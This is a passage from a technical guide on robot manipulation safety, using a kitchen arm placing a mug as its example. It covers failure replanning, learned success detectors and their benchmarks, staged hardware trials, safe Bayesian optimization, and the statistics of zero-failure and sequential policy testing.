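| Ask a person | Retries have failed or the scene is confusing | The failure is only seconds away | The person reaches toward the arm |

In the CheckVLA tests, a new chunk took about 0.3 seconds to compute, and the robot kept executing the old commands in the meantime. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of replanning after the same alarms. Waiting for the old chunk to end turned 7.4% of the attempts from failures into successes and 4.8% from successes into failures. When the new chunk immediately replaced the old one and ignored the commands already under way, the figures were 10.1% and 8.9%. CheckVLA's own method makes the new chunk begin with the commands the robot will carry out anyway, and it keeps more of the old chunk if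 the score only just exceeded the threshold. With this method, 16.9% of the attempts changed from failures into successes and 2.8% from successes into failures.

Most alarms in that test therefore did not lead to a rescue, even with the best method. Sometimes the alarm comes too late, and sometimes the policy cannot produce a better motion. A new chunk also has to pass the same reachable-set check as any other before the arm carries it out.

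Stopping also takes time. The arm in the earlier separation example takes 0.4 seconds to react and brake from 1 m/s, so a 410 ms warning would be just enough. The arm should stop along the fail-safe trajectory that the program has already checked, with the gripper closed. Mahato and Ren also tried repeating the last command and sending a dummy command, but they do not regard either as a way to recover. Repeating a command could be dangerous near the shelf, since a forward command would keep pushing the gripper forward.

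The robot needs to observe the scene again before it retries, because the alarm does not show what went wrong. It can recheck the preconditions: whether it still holds the mug, whether the spot is still free, and whether the glass is where it was. The number of retries also needs a limit. After the first intervention, the attempt no longer resembles the uninterrupted successes used to set the threshold, so the bound on false alarms no longer applies.

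Asking a person is the slowest option, and people will start to ignore a robot that asks too often. Wan and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, which asks for help when a state is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, but keeps the number of interventions within a set limit. Sirius-Fleet, a system for groups of robots, relaxes its alarm thresholds as the policies improve. The kitchen arm should stop before it asks, so that the person can safely take the mug from the gripper.

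## Judging from sensor data whether the attempt worked

Once the arm has released the mug and pulled back, the robot must check whether the clauses of its success predicate are true. It can measure some quantities directly, such as how far its gripper is open. For others it needs a *success detector*, a learned model that judges from sensor data whether an attempt succeeded. Some success detectors learn one task from about a thousand labeled images, while others are general vision-language models that accept any instruction. A person can also check the result by looking at the shelf.

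### Matching the judge to the clause

No single judge suits all seven clauses of the mug predicate:

| Clause | Suitable judge | How it can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| On the shelf | Classifier trained on images of this shelf | The mug hides its own base, which sticks out over the edge |
| Upright | The same classifier | The mug leans toward or away from the camera |
| Released | Finger encoders | The handle hangs on an open finger |
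| Withdrawn | Joint encoders and the place of release | The mug moved along with the gripper |
| Stable | Images from the start and end of the 3 s | The mug slides too slowly to see |
| Glass undisturbed | Images from before and after the attempt | The arm or the mug blocks the view |
| In time | Clock | The clock starts late |

Direct measurements are fast and have known errors, but they mostly describe the robot itself and whatever it is holding. Suppose the mug's handle is 12 mm thick. The fingers stop at 12 mm if they grip it and close completely if they miss, so the robot can detect an empty grasp before it moves toward the shelf. The robot could check most of the other clauses by tracking the mug's position, but the kitchen camera's 2 cm error is too large for the tolerances in the predicate.

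A general vision-language model is most useful for a new task, when nobody has labeled any images yet. Human judgment takes much more time. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that an evaluation of the OpenVLA policy took more than 2,500 rollouts and 100 hours of human work, including resetting the scene. It makes more sense for people to label examples for the other judges and decide unclear cases than to judge every attempt.

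A detector can check the success condition as a whole or check each clause separately. Separate checks show which clause failed, but their false rejections add up. If the detector uses camera images to check four clauses and wrongly rejects 5% of good placements on each, it rejects almost 19% of good placements overall, assuming the errors are independent.

### A classifier for one task

Zhou and colleagues built AutoEval to test policies on a real robot arm with nobody present. After each attempt, a classifier labels the final image as a success or failure, a second policy puts the objects back, and the next attempt begins.

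To train a classifier, someone steered the arm through successes and failures for less than ten minutes, producing about 1,000 images to label. The researchers then trained a small vision-language model to answer one question, such as whether the drawer is open. They used a classifier only if it was more than 95% accurate on new images. Otherwise, they added the images it had misjudged to the training data and retrained it.

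For some scenes, the classifier could also label the result "invalid", for example when an object had rolled out of reach, and the system could then call a person. Limits on the arm's workspace and the effort of each joint protected the equipment from bad policies. In one 24-hour run, the system completed about 850 attempts, and a person had to help three times. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the run took about three minutes of human work, compared with 16 hours for the same number of attempts run by hand.

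They also compared AutoEval with human-run tests on five tasks and six policies, with 50 attempts for each combination. AutoEval counted 408 successes in 1,500 attempts, and human evaluators counted 379. The two counts were equal in 18 of the 30 combinations, AutoEval's was higher in ten, and the human count was higher in two. AutoEval therefore seems to overcount successes slightly, although some of the difference may be due to chance if the two methods judged separate attempts. The largest gap was in folding a cloth, where AutoEval counted 12 successes for one policy and human evaluators counted 3.

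In 50 closely reviewed attempts to put a toy eggplant into a sink, the system wrongly recorded three successes after failing to reset the scene. The eggplant may already have been in the sink when those attempts began. Testing the success condition before the arm moves would detect this.

These classifiers worked with a fixed camera and constant lighting. A similar mug classifier would take a few hours to set up, but it would need retesting, and perhaps retraining, if someone moved the camera or the lamp.

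### How well general models judge

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 attempts, 1,176 of them failures and 1,021 successes. The attempts came from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. About three-quarters of the failures occurred naturally, and people staged most of the others or created them by editing data. Each detector received the instruction and the recording, usually as video or as 32 still images, and had to classify the attempt as a success or a failure.

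Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, with an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, followed by the open model Gemma-4-31B with 0.75. Scores depended heavily on what the detector had to see. On one source with simple tabletop tasks, Gemma reached 0.95. On assembly tasks that require close contact between parts, the 13 detectors averaged 0.52, barely better than guessing, and none exceeded 0.60. The visible difference between a peg that is fully in its hole and one that isn't may be only a few dozen pixels. Similarly, a detector should easily notice a mug on the floor but may miss one still hanging on the robot's finger just above the shelf.

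Five of the detectors were vision-language models that their developers had trained further to recognize robot failures. All five scored lower than the models they started from, though two of the differences were negligible.

| Specialized detector | Its score | Score of its base model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
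| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

To find out why detectors fail, the researchers read Gemma's reasoning for some of its errors. The reasoning often described the evidence as unclear, but Gemma still answered "success". In one recording, an apple fell on its way to a bowl and never reappeared, but Gemma's reasoning described it as clearly visible in the bowl. More reasoning did not seem to help, since wrong answers came with longer reasoning than right ones (1,868 characters on average, compared with 1,464). This was an informal look at one model, so it doesn't establish how common the bias toward "success" is. RoboFAC and ViFailback had the opposite bias and answered "failure" to almost everything.

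Navasardyan and colleagues tried two ways to improve the results without retraining. One was a majority vote of the three best detectors, which scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best detector alone, but took about three times as much computation. On contact-rich assembly, the vote scored only 0.55.

Cropping the image worked somewhat better. A model first received four images and the instruction, but not the outcome, and drew a rectangle around the area that would show whether the attempt had worked. The detector then received only that area. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, average balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 points, from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but turned 160 correct ones wrong. It helped most in a simulated set with a wide view of the scene (10.7 points) and made results worse on three of the 13 sources in the average. For the mug, an engineer could set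 the rectangle by hand, because the free spot on the shelf is always in the same part of the image.

### Why other tests report better results

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports much higher accuracy for an open detector with 27 billion parameters. The detector receives ten images from the main camera, plus the last image from any other cameras, and outputs the probability that the attempt succeeded. On 268 new attempts by SO-101 robot arms, its balanced accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 88.1% for its base model.

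RoboJev's training data included other attempts by the same type of arm, some in the same surroundings. On 459 attempts from laboratories and robots absent from its robot-specific training data, its balanced accuracy fell to 78.2%, close to the best FailBench score. Its base model scored slightly higher on the same attempts, at 79.4%. The robot-specific training clearly helped with the familiar robot but not with unfamiliar ones.

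RoboJev's ROC-AUC for those 459 attempts looks better, at 0.890, but it doesn't depend on a threshold, whereas the balanced accuracy was calculated with a probability threshold of 0.5. On the unfamiliar robots, RoboJev's probabilities were often too low, so it probably rejected many real successes. An engineer could choose a better threshold using some labeled local attempts.

Chen tested several of the strongest models of late 2026, which FailBench did not include, giving them four images per attempt. On the SO-101 attempts, GPT-6 Astra reached 93.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 91.9%. On FailBench attempts from the same original collection, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 and Gemma 0.78. Although the two selections differ, the gap is large enough to suggest that newer models are much better at judging this robot's attempts. But on the unfamiliar laboratories and robots, four of the newest general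 models scored between 73.9% and 79.1%.

A test set that contains mostly failures can also make a detector look better than it is. RoboFAC's reported accuracy was 80.6% on a set in which 79.7% of the attempts had failed, so a program that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well. FailSense has a different problem. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) created failures by pairing a good recording with a wrong instruction, such as a video of a red block with the command to lift the blue one. The detector, FailSense, reached 90% accuracy on simulated examples of this kind and 74% on real ones after some further training. A detector can recognize the wrong block without being able to notice a slightly loose grasp, which may be one reason FailSense scored 0.50 in FailBench.

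A detector's training data also needs varied failures. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on real failures from one type of robot and on artificial failures, which they made from recordings of many robots by changing the instruction or cutting a successful video short. Without the artificial failures, the smaller detector's average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 on a scale from 1 to 5, although its error on the robot with real failures hardly changed.

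Lee and colleagues used the same scale to compare 22 models on 2,831 attempts. Their larger detector had the lowest average error, 0.665, just ahead of GPT-5 mini with 0.691. Errors varied widely between data sets. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one and 1.366 on another, so its overall average of 0.811 poorly predicts its error in a particular kitchen.

An average error also doesn't show whether a model more often accepts failures or rejects successes. Wan and colleagues note that the models in these tests made both kinds of mistake on tasks that people judge easily, and that one accepted a failed attempt to open a drawer. They recommend reporting false acceptances and false rejections separately, with the number of labeled attempts used to calculate each figure.

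### How a weak detector can still help

In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) used their detector to decide when a robot should try again. Guardian checked the robot's plan and then each step, and the robot could replan or retry up to three times. On ten simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 0.45 to 0.54, even though Guardian scored only 0.63 in FailBench.

Part of the explanation is familiarity, since Guardian had trained on other tasks in the same simulator. But retries can also help when the detector is weak. Suppose the policy succeeds with probability p, and the detector accepts a share a of the successes and rejects a share b of the failures. It then accepts a share A of all attempts:

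A = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

If the robot makes one new attempt after each rejection, its final success rate is

p × a + (1 − A) × p

This is higher than p whenever a + b is greater than 1, that is, whenever balanced accuracy is above 0.5. With p = 0.45 and a = b = 0.63, the success rate rises to about 51%.

The calculation assumes that a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first and that repeating a successful attempt does no harm. In the mug example, a false rejection sends the arm past the glass again, so a detector that is only slightly better than guessing could do more harm than good.

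Pacaud and colleagues tested a real arm on three tasks under normal conditions and again while a person moved or swapped objects, with 60 attempts in each condition. Without a detector, the robot succeeded 34 times under normal conditions and 9 times with disturbances. With Guardian's base model, which had not been trained on robot failures, it succeeded 28 times under normal conditions and 25 times with disturbances. The drop from 34 to 28 could be chance, but the researchers attribute it to the model's poor ability to tell success from failure. With Guardian itself, the robot succeeded 44 times under normal conditions and 38 times with disturbances.

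### From judged successes to real ones

The value of a verdict also depends on how often the policy succeeds. Suppose a detector correctly identifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures. The table shows the results for 1,000 attempts by a good policy and by a poor one.

| | Policy succeeds 90% of the time | Policy succeeds 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 693 | 154 |
| Failures accepted | 23 | 184 |
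| Successes rejected | 207 | 46 |
| Failures rejected | 77 | 616 |
| Judged success rate | 71.6% | 33.8% |
| Share of accepted attempts that failed | 3.2% | 54.4% |
| Share of rejected attempts that succeeded | 72.9% | 6.9% |

With the good policy, an accepted attempt is almost certainly a success, but nearly three-quarters of the rejections are wrong. With the poor policy, more than half of the accepted attempts are failures. A detector that is right 95% of the time would reduce that share to 17%. A newly trained policy may well resemble the poor one, so its owner should be especially careful about trusting the detector when it reports success.

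Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so a detector that leans toward accepting attempts could score 0.77 by classifying 95% of successes and 59% of failures correctly. With the poor policy, 63% of the attempts it accepted would be failures.

The judged success rate is too low for the good policy and too high for the poor one, but an engineer can correct it. If the detector accepts a share j of all attempts, then

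j = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Solving for the true success rate gives

p = (j + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

For the good policy, the corrected estimate is (0.716 + 0.77 − 1) / 0.54 = 0.90. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction requires a + b to be greater than 1 and becomes unreliable when the sum is close to 1. Dividing by 0.54 nearly doubles any random error in j. With 100 attempts by the good policy, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, compared with about 6 if a person had judged the attempts without error. The true margin is wider because a and b are also estimates. If the engineer measures each on 50 labeled attempts, an estimate of 77% could easily be off by 12 points.

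The values of a and b must also come from attempts like the new ones, with the same task, camera and mix of failures. Suppose the detector rejects 77% of the failures in the labeled set, which are mostly mugs on the floor. The new policy mostly fails by leaving mugs too close to the edge, and the detector rejects only 60% of its failures. If the policy succeeds 20% of the time, the detector accepts 47.4% of its attempts, and the formula gives a success rate of 45%. Retraining the policy can easily change its mix of failures, so somebody should label a new sample afterwards. The type of recording also matters, as Wan and colleagues describe a detector whose accuracy differed by eight points between real videos and videos of the same tasks generated by a world model.

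Finally, the formula corrects only the overall rate. It does not show which of the accepted mugs are really in the right place.

### Getting better evidence

A second camera can show what the first one misses. When Pacaud and colleagues trained their detector with different inputs, its accuracy at judging whether a step had worked rose from 0.72 with one view to 0.83 with several views given as separate images. Combining the views into one grid gave only 0.74. More views are not always enough. In one FailBench recording, some grapes seemed to be in the gripper from one angle, but two other angles showed them still on the table, yet Gemma judged the attempt a success. For the mug, a camera at shelf height would show a gap under the base better than one on the ceiling.

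Images from earlier in the attempt help too. On attempts from the unfamiliar laboratories and robots, RoboJev's ROC-AUC was 0.776 when it was given only the final images, instead of 0.890. The final image cannot show, for example, whether the glass has moved since the start. The extra images need not cause much delay, since RoboJev takes about 0.26 seconds per attempt on a data-center processor.

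Touch, force and sound should help most with the contact problems that cameras handle badly. A force sensor can detect a peg reaching the bottom of its hole, and a microphone might pick up the clink of the forearm against the glass. Navasardyan and colleagues tested only the images in FailBench, so their results don't show how much these signals would improve the verdict. Four of FailBench's sources include force or sound recordings that could be used to measure this.

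The robot could also test the result physically. After grasping the mug, it can lift it by 1 cm and check whether the wrist sensor registers the extra 3.4 newtons. A gentle tug could show whether a plug is firmly in its socket, which is hard to see in an image. Pushing or tugging is less suitable for a mug on a shelf, because the arm could move the mug out of place while checking it. With a friction coefficient of 0.36, the mug would slide under a sideways push of about 1.2 newtons, and the wrist sensor may be off by 1 newton. FailBench, RoboJev and RoboReward all use finished recordings, so none of them measures how much a physical test helps.

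Even people cannot always tell whether an attempt worked. Chen had one person label 200 videos from public data sets, and that person could not tell the outcome of 65. RoboJev's 93.3% accuracy on this set covers only the other 135. A detector that can answer only "success" or "failure" would have to guess on many of the 65 unclear videos, so detectors should also be able to answer "unsure".

Conformal prediction can set the thresholds for calling an attempt a success, a failure or unsure. Suppose somebody has labeled 99 failures and 99 successes, and the detector has given each a probability of success. The engineer sorts the failures from lowest to highest probability and accepts a new attempt only if it scores above the 95th, say 0.85. At most 5% of new failures should then be accepted. The engineer sorts the successes the same way and rejects a new attempt only if it scores below the fifth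 lowest, say 0.30, so at most 5% of new successes should be rejected. Scores from 0.30 to 0.85 count as unsure. Both error rates are averages and hold only for attempts of the same kind as the labeled ones.

With a weak detector, the range between the two limits will be wide, and the robot will often be unsure whether the attempt worked. It can then take another picture from a different angle before asking a person, and it should leave the mug where it is until the person answers.

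## Running the first hardware trials and deciding how many are enough

The policy, safety filter, failure monitor and success test can each work alone but fail when combined on the real arm. For example, the filter may slow the arm so much that the monitor raises a false alarm. The first hardware trials should expose such problems under conditions where a mistake does little damage. The engineer then needs to run enough trials to estimate how often the arm will fail in daily use.

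### Five stages with stopping rules

The trials can start where a mistake costs nothing and then add one danger at a time. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, describe the first part of this order. Recorded data come first, then simulation, and slow hardware trials are for questions that the cheaper tests cannot settle. For the mug, a programme might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

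| Stage | Setup | Move on after | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Varied positions of mug and glass, a simulated hand | 299 attempts in a row within all safety limits | The arm breaks a safety limit |
| Empty workspace | Real arm, empty gripper, bare shelf, nobody within reach | 20 motions and 20 test stops | The arm leaves its planned path or brakes later than the checks assume |
| Low speed and force | Plastic mug, no glass, at most 0.10 m/s and 5 N | 20 attempts | The force exceeds 5 N, or the arm drops the mug twice |
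| Soft objects | Plastic mug, clear plastic cup instead of the glass, foam hand on a stick, rising speed | 59 attempts in a row at the final speed without a forbidden contact | The arm hits the cup, or touches the foam hand while moving |
| Real conditions | Real mug and glass, a person with an emergency stop | The number of attempts fixed in advance | The arm touches the person while moving, or breaks something |

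After a stop, the engineer finds the cause, fixes it and restarts that stage's trial count from zero. If the fix changes the policy, the earlier stages need new trials too.

Simulation is a better first test than comparing the policy's commands with recorded demonstrations. Gao and colleagues cite a study of six versions of a robot policy in which the error against recorded commands predicted real success poorly, with a correlation of 0.308. Success in a simulator that matched the real scene had a correlation of 0.924 with real success. However, Peng and colleagues found almost no agreement between simulated and real violation rates, so a clean simulation record is only a reason to start hardware trials.

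The engineer can use trials in the empty workspace to check the numbers behind the safety proofs. For example, the separation distance of 1.04 m is based on the assumption that the arm brakes from 1.0 m/s in 0.3 s. If the arm takes 0.35 s to stop in the trials, the distance must increase by about 10 cm.

At 0.10 m/s the arm has less than a sixth of the kinetic energy it has at 0.25 m/s, so a collision does less damage. But coffee that stays in the mug at low speed may slosh out at normal speed, so slow trials aren't evidence about fast ones. The stand-in for the glass should be transparent, because a depth camera detects an opaque foam cylinder much more easily than a real glass.

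Twenty attempts reliably reveal only frequent faults. A fault that occurs in 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20 attempts, while one that occurs in 1% of attempts has only an 18% chance.

### Choosing the next speed to try

In the soft-object stage, somebody has to decide how fast the arm should move next. *Safe Bayesian optimization* bases this decision on the results so far. The best-known algorithm of this type is SafeOpt, which Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, first applied to a real robot. It works in a loop:

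1. Start from a setting that is known to be safe, even if it performs badly.
2. Run a trial and measure the safety margin, which is positive if the robot stayed within the limit.
3. Fit a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a mean margin μ and an uncertainty σ (a standard deviation) for every setting. It assumes that similar settings give similar results, so σ is small near settings the robot has tried and grows with distance from them.
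4. Compute the lower bound μ − βσ for every setting, where β is a safety factor, and rule out all settings whose lower bound is below zero.
5. Of the remaining settings, keep those that might be the best and those that might show further settings to be safe. Try the one with the largest uncertainty.

Suppose the arm has passed the plastic cup at 0.10 m/s. The safety margin is the smallest measured distance between the forearm and the cup, minus the required 7 cm. With β = 2, the model might give these values for two higher speeds:

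| Speed | Mean μ | Uncertainty σ | Lower bound μ − 2σ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 m/s | 2.0 cm | 0.6 cm | 0.8 cm | May try |
| 0.20 m/s | 1.6 cm | 1.1 cm | −0.6 cm | Not yet |

The predicted mean margin at 0.20 m/s is also positive, but the uncertainty is too large. The arm therefore tries 0.15 m/s first and measures a margin of 1.9 cm. This result also updates the model's prediction for 0.20 m/s, where the mean might now be 1.5 cm and the uncertainty 0.7 cm. The lower bound (the mean minus twice the uncertainty) is then 0.1 cm, so the arm may try that speed next.

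Berkenkamp and colleagues tested SafeOpt on a small four-rotor drone that had to move sideways by one meter. The algorithm tuned two numbers in the drone's controller, choosing from 10,000 combinations, some of which were certain to cause a crash. It began with a stable but sluggish controller, and a setting counted as safe if the drone did not fly much worse than it had with that controller. All 30 settings that SafeOpt tried met this standard. Ordinary Bayesian optimization, which has no safety rule, would have begun with the most uncertain setting, which makes the drone unstable.

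The next experiments, in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016), used a different controller and showed how much the outcome depends on the written limit. When the only limit was on how closely the drone followed its target, the algorithm chose increasingly aggressive settings until the drone crashed. Such settings follow the target well in theory but amplify sensor noise. The researchers then added a maximum rotation speed of 0.5 radians per second and required the lower bound to be above zero for both limits. The algorithm then stopped expanding before it broke either one.

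The researchers also used the method to raise the drone's speed gradually. The drone first learned to fly a one-meter-radius circle at 1 m/s. The model then generalized from those flights to slightly higher speeds, and the researchers always chose the highest speed for which it already had a safe setting. The drone reached 1.8 m/s without breaking a limit. An engineer could raise the kitchen arm's speed in the same way.

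SafeOpt can tune only a handful of settings, such as a speed limit and a filter gain, not the millions of parameters in a learned policy.

### Why SafeOpt may be less safe than its theorem

The safety theorem in the 2016 paper requires a particular value of β:

β = B + 4s × √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here δ is the tolerated probability of any violation in the whole series of trials, s describes the measurement noise, and γ is the most information the trials could provide about the margin. B is an upper limit on the *norm* of the true margin function. The norm measures how irregular the function is under the model's assumptions.

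In their experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 instead. They explain that a constant β roughly limits the risk in each trial, not in the whole series. If the model is correct and the lower bound is exactly zero, a trial has about a 2.3% chance of a violation, and 30 such trials with independent errors have about a 50% chance of at least one. Most trials are further from the limit, so the real risk is lower, but the theorem no longer bounds it.

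Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, write that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation replaced the proven factor in the bounds with a rule of thumb, usually 2. In their numerical experiments, such rules led to significant errors in the bounds, even for fairly well-behaved functions.

Using the proven factor does not solve the problem, because the engineer has to supply B. Fiedler and colleagues argue that there is currently no way to derive B from what engineers usually know about a machine. If B is too small, the algorithm can try unsafe settings, as it did in their experiments. If the engineer chooses a large B to be careful, the algorithm may never leave its starting point. With B = 5, for example, β is at least 5, and the lower bound for 0.15 m/s drops to 2.0 − 5 × 0.6 = −1.0 cm.

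Their experiments used artificial functions, so the results do not show that the quadrotor flights were riskier than they looked. But 30 flights without a violation are weak evidence of safety. Even if the flights were independent trials of a single setting, they would be compatible with a violation rate of almost 10%.

The remedy that Fiedler and colleagues propose is called LoSBO. It still uses a Gaussian process to choose the most useful setting, but a simpler rule decides which settings are safe. The rule needs a *Lipschitz bound* L, which is the most that the margin can change per unit of change in the setting, and a maximum measurement error E. A new setting is safe if, for at least one earlier trial,

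measured margin − E − L × (distance between the two settings) ≥ 0

Suppose the arm measured a margin of 2.4 cm at 0.10 m/s, E is 0.5 cm, and the margin can shrink by at most 1 cm for every 0.05 m/s of extra speed. At 0.15 m/s, the margin is at least 2.4 − 0.5 − 1.0 = 0.9 cm, so the arm may try that speed. At 0.20 m/s, the lower bound is −0.1 cm, so the arm may not try that speed yet. If it measures 1.9 cm at 0.15 m/s, the lower bound at 0.20 m/s rises to 0.4 cm, and the arm may try it.

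L has a physical meaning, so an engineer can estimate it from the arm's mechanics or a good simulation. Changing β no longer affects safety. But the rule fails if L is wrong, for example because the arm starts to vibrate at 0.18 m/s and its margin suddenly drops by 3 cm. It also fails if the sensor error has no maximum, as with a camera looking at glass.

The evidence for LoSBO, like the evidence for the criticism, comes from tests on artificial functions. The full paper, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), does not guarantee that LoSBO explores enough, and lists such a guarantee as future work. The arm could therefore remain safe but never reach a speed it could have used.

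### What a clean record proves

Once the settings are final, the engineer can start counting trials. If the arm fails in a share p of attempts, the probability that it completes n independent attempts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 4.8% for p = 5% and n = 59. So if the arm completes 59 attempts without a failure, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 5%. The 95% means that an arm with a failure rate of 5% or more would pass this test less than 5% of the time, not that the claim has a 95% probability of being true.

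| Claim about the failure rate | Attempts without a failure | Time at two minutes per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 2 hours |
| Below 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes zero-failure testing as well established in mechanical and electrical engineering. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the upper limit on the failure rate after n attempts without a failure. At 95% confidence, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Reaching the same limit at lower confidence takes fewer attempts. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing learned policies, requires about 45 attempts without a failure for a limit of 5% at 90% confidence.

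A single failure makes the test much longer. To claim a failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence, the engineer needs 93 attempts if one of them fails and 124 if two fail. The closer the true rate is to the limit, the more attempts the engineer needs to show that it is below the limit.

Papers on robot learning often report 20 trials or fewer. If all 20 succeed, the success rate is at least 86.1% with one-sided 95% confidence. The usual two-sided 95% interval starts lower, at 83.2%, because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Both figures are correct, so a report should state which one it uses. For the arm that placed the mug safely in 48 of 50 tries, the two-sided interval runs from about 86% to 99.5%.

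*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) uses a less common lower bound that needs as few trials as possible. It adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the number of successes, which makes the bound slightly tighter than the standard exact one. Gao and colleagues report that 38 successes in 50 trials gave a lower bound of 64.1%, well below the observed success rate of 76%. The same trials would give a slightly different bound with another random number.

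Whether a 1% limit on the failure rate is good enough depends on the harm a failure would do. If the arm places ten mugs a day, a 1% rate means about one failure every ten days. That may be tolerable if a mug ends up too close to the wall, but not if the arm hits someone's hand. Even 100 hours of perfect trials could not rule out a failure every hundred days. For harm to people, the engineer therefore has to rely mainly on the reachable-set check and use the trials to test the check's assumptions about braking, sensing and delay.

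### Comparing two policies

Suppose the engineer wants to keep the better of two versions of the mug policy. Gao and colleagues calculate that if the true success rates are 60% and 70%, the engineer needs about 356 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test would also have a 5% chance of finding a difference if there were none.

A success rate from a small test is much less precise than it looks. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, runs ten trials per task, which gives a margin of error of about 30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task, which reduces the margin to about 10 points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, gives an example with 20 trials per policy in which the scores differed by 18 points, yet there was still more than a one in ten chance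 that the lower-scoring policy was actually better.

Running both policies from the same starting positions makes the comparison fairer and can reduce the number of trials needed. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies, which succeeded in 72% and 80% of attempts. Both always succeeded from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from a fourth, so a policy given more of the easy positions by chance would have looked much better. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also recommend alternating the policies within a single session, without telling the evaluator which one is running.

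### Stopping early without cheating

A *sequential test* lets the engineer check the results after every trial and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Doing this with an ordinary test isn't valid, because chance alone will sometimes make one policy look better for a while.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a sequential test called N-SCORE for graded scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of subtasks that the robot completed. It tests whether a new policy is better on average than an old one. The evidence X starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the program updates it:

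X_new = X_old × (1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score))

The program sets ξ, a number between 0 and 1, before each pair of trials. For a 5% risk of error, the engineer stops the test when X reaches 1/0.05 = 20 and concludes that the new policy is better. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, whatever the values of ξ. By a theorem, the probability that X ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so the engineer can check X as often as they like.

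Suppose ξ is 0.5 and the new policy scores 0.9 in every trial while the old one scores 0.5. Each pair of trials multiplies X by 1.2, so X passes 20 after 17 pairs. Real scores vary, so X would sometimes fall.

Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE to trials from an earlier study. The original plan for five real-robot tasks was 50 trials per policy and task, or 500 in total. N-SCORE needed 286, while the best sequential test for plain success or failure needed 376. In an apple-cutting task, graded scores distinguished the policies after 29 trials each, but success rates didn't distinguish them even after 50. On simulated tasks, N-SCORE needed 598 trials out of 2,000.

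Most of this saving comes from stopping early and using graded scores rather than from N-SCORE itself. An older sequential method that also accepts graded scores needed only 260 of the 500 real trials. N-SCORE clearly did better in a comparison of four policies on another set of real-robot data, where it needed 1,419 trials instead of 1,881 and distinguished two policies that the older method could not tell apart.

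Graded scores usually measure progress and not safety, so the engineer still has to count safety violations separately.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Simulated trials cost little but may be wrong in a consistent direction. SureSim, a method that Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) present in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measures this error and corrects for it. The engineer draws many setups at random, simulates all of them and also runs a random few on the real robot. In its simplest form, the estimate is

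real success rate ≈ average of the additional simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose the arm succeeds in 70% of 700 simulated attempts. The engineer runs another 60 setups both in simulation and on the real arm, which succeeds in 68% of the simulated attempts and 58% of the real ones. The method subtracts this 10-point difference from the original 70%, giving an estimated real success rate of 60%. It also computes a confidence interval that remains valid even with few real trials and a poor simulator.

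The researchers tested SureSim on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photo. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they wanted to know how well it would handle other objects. For this policy, each real result was the average score from five starting positions. With 60 such results and 700 additional simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval was 16.0 points wide, compared with 18.7 points for the real results alone. Adding the simulated results saved over 25% of the hardware trials.

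For a second policy, π0, SureSim's saving was over 20% when the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.59. Without the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about zero and SureSim saved nothing. Simulation helps only if the difference between real and simulated results varies less than the real results do. The engineer can check this on the first pairs of real and simulated trials, before building thousands of simulated scenes.

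SureSim is therefore useful for estimating the mug policy's success rate, but it probably won't help much with safety. A 16-point interval is far too wide to show that the arm breaks a glass in less than 1% of attempts.

### What breaks the arithmetic

All these calculations require independent trials under the same conditions. Vincent and colleagues recommend setting the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting positions in a written test plan before the first trial. This prevents some of the errors described below.

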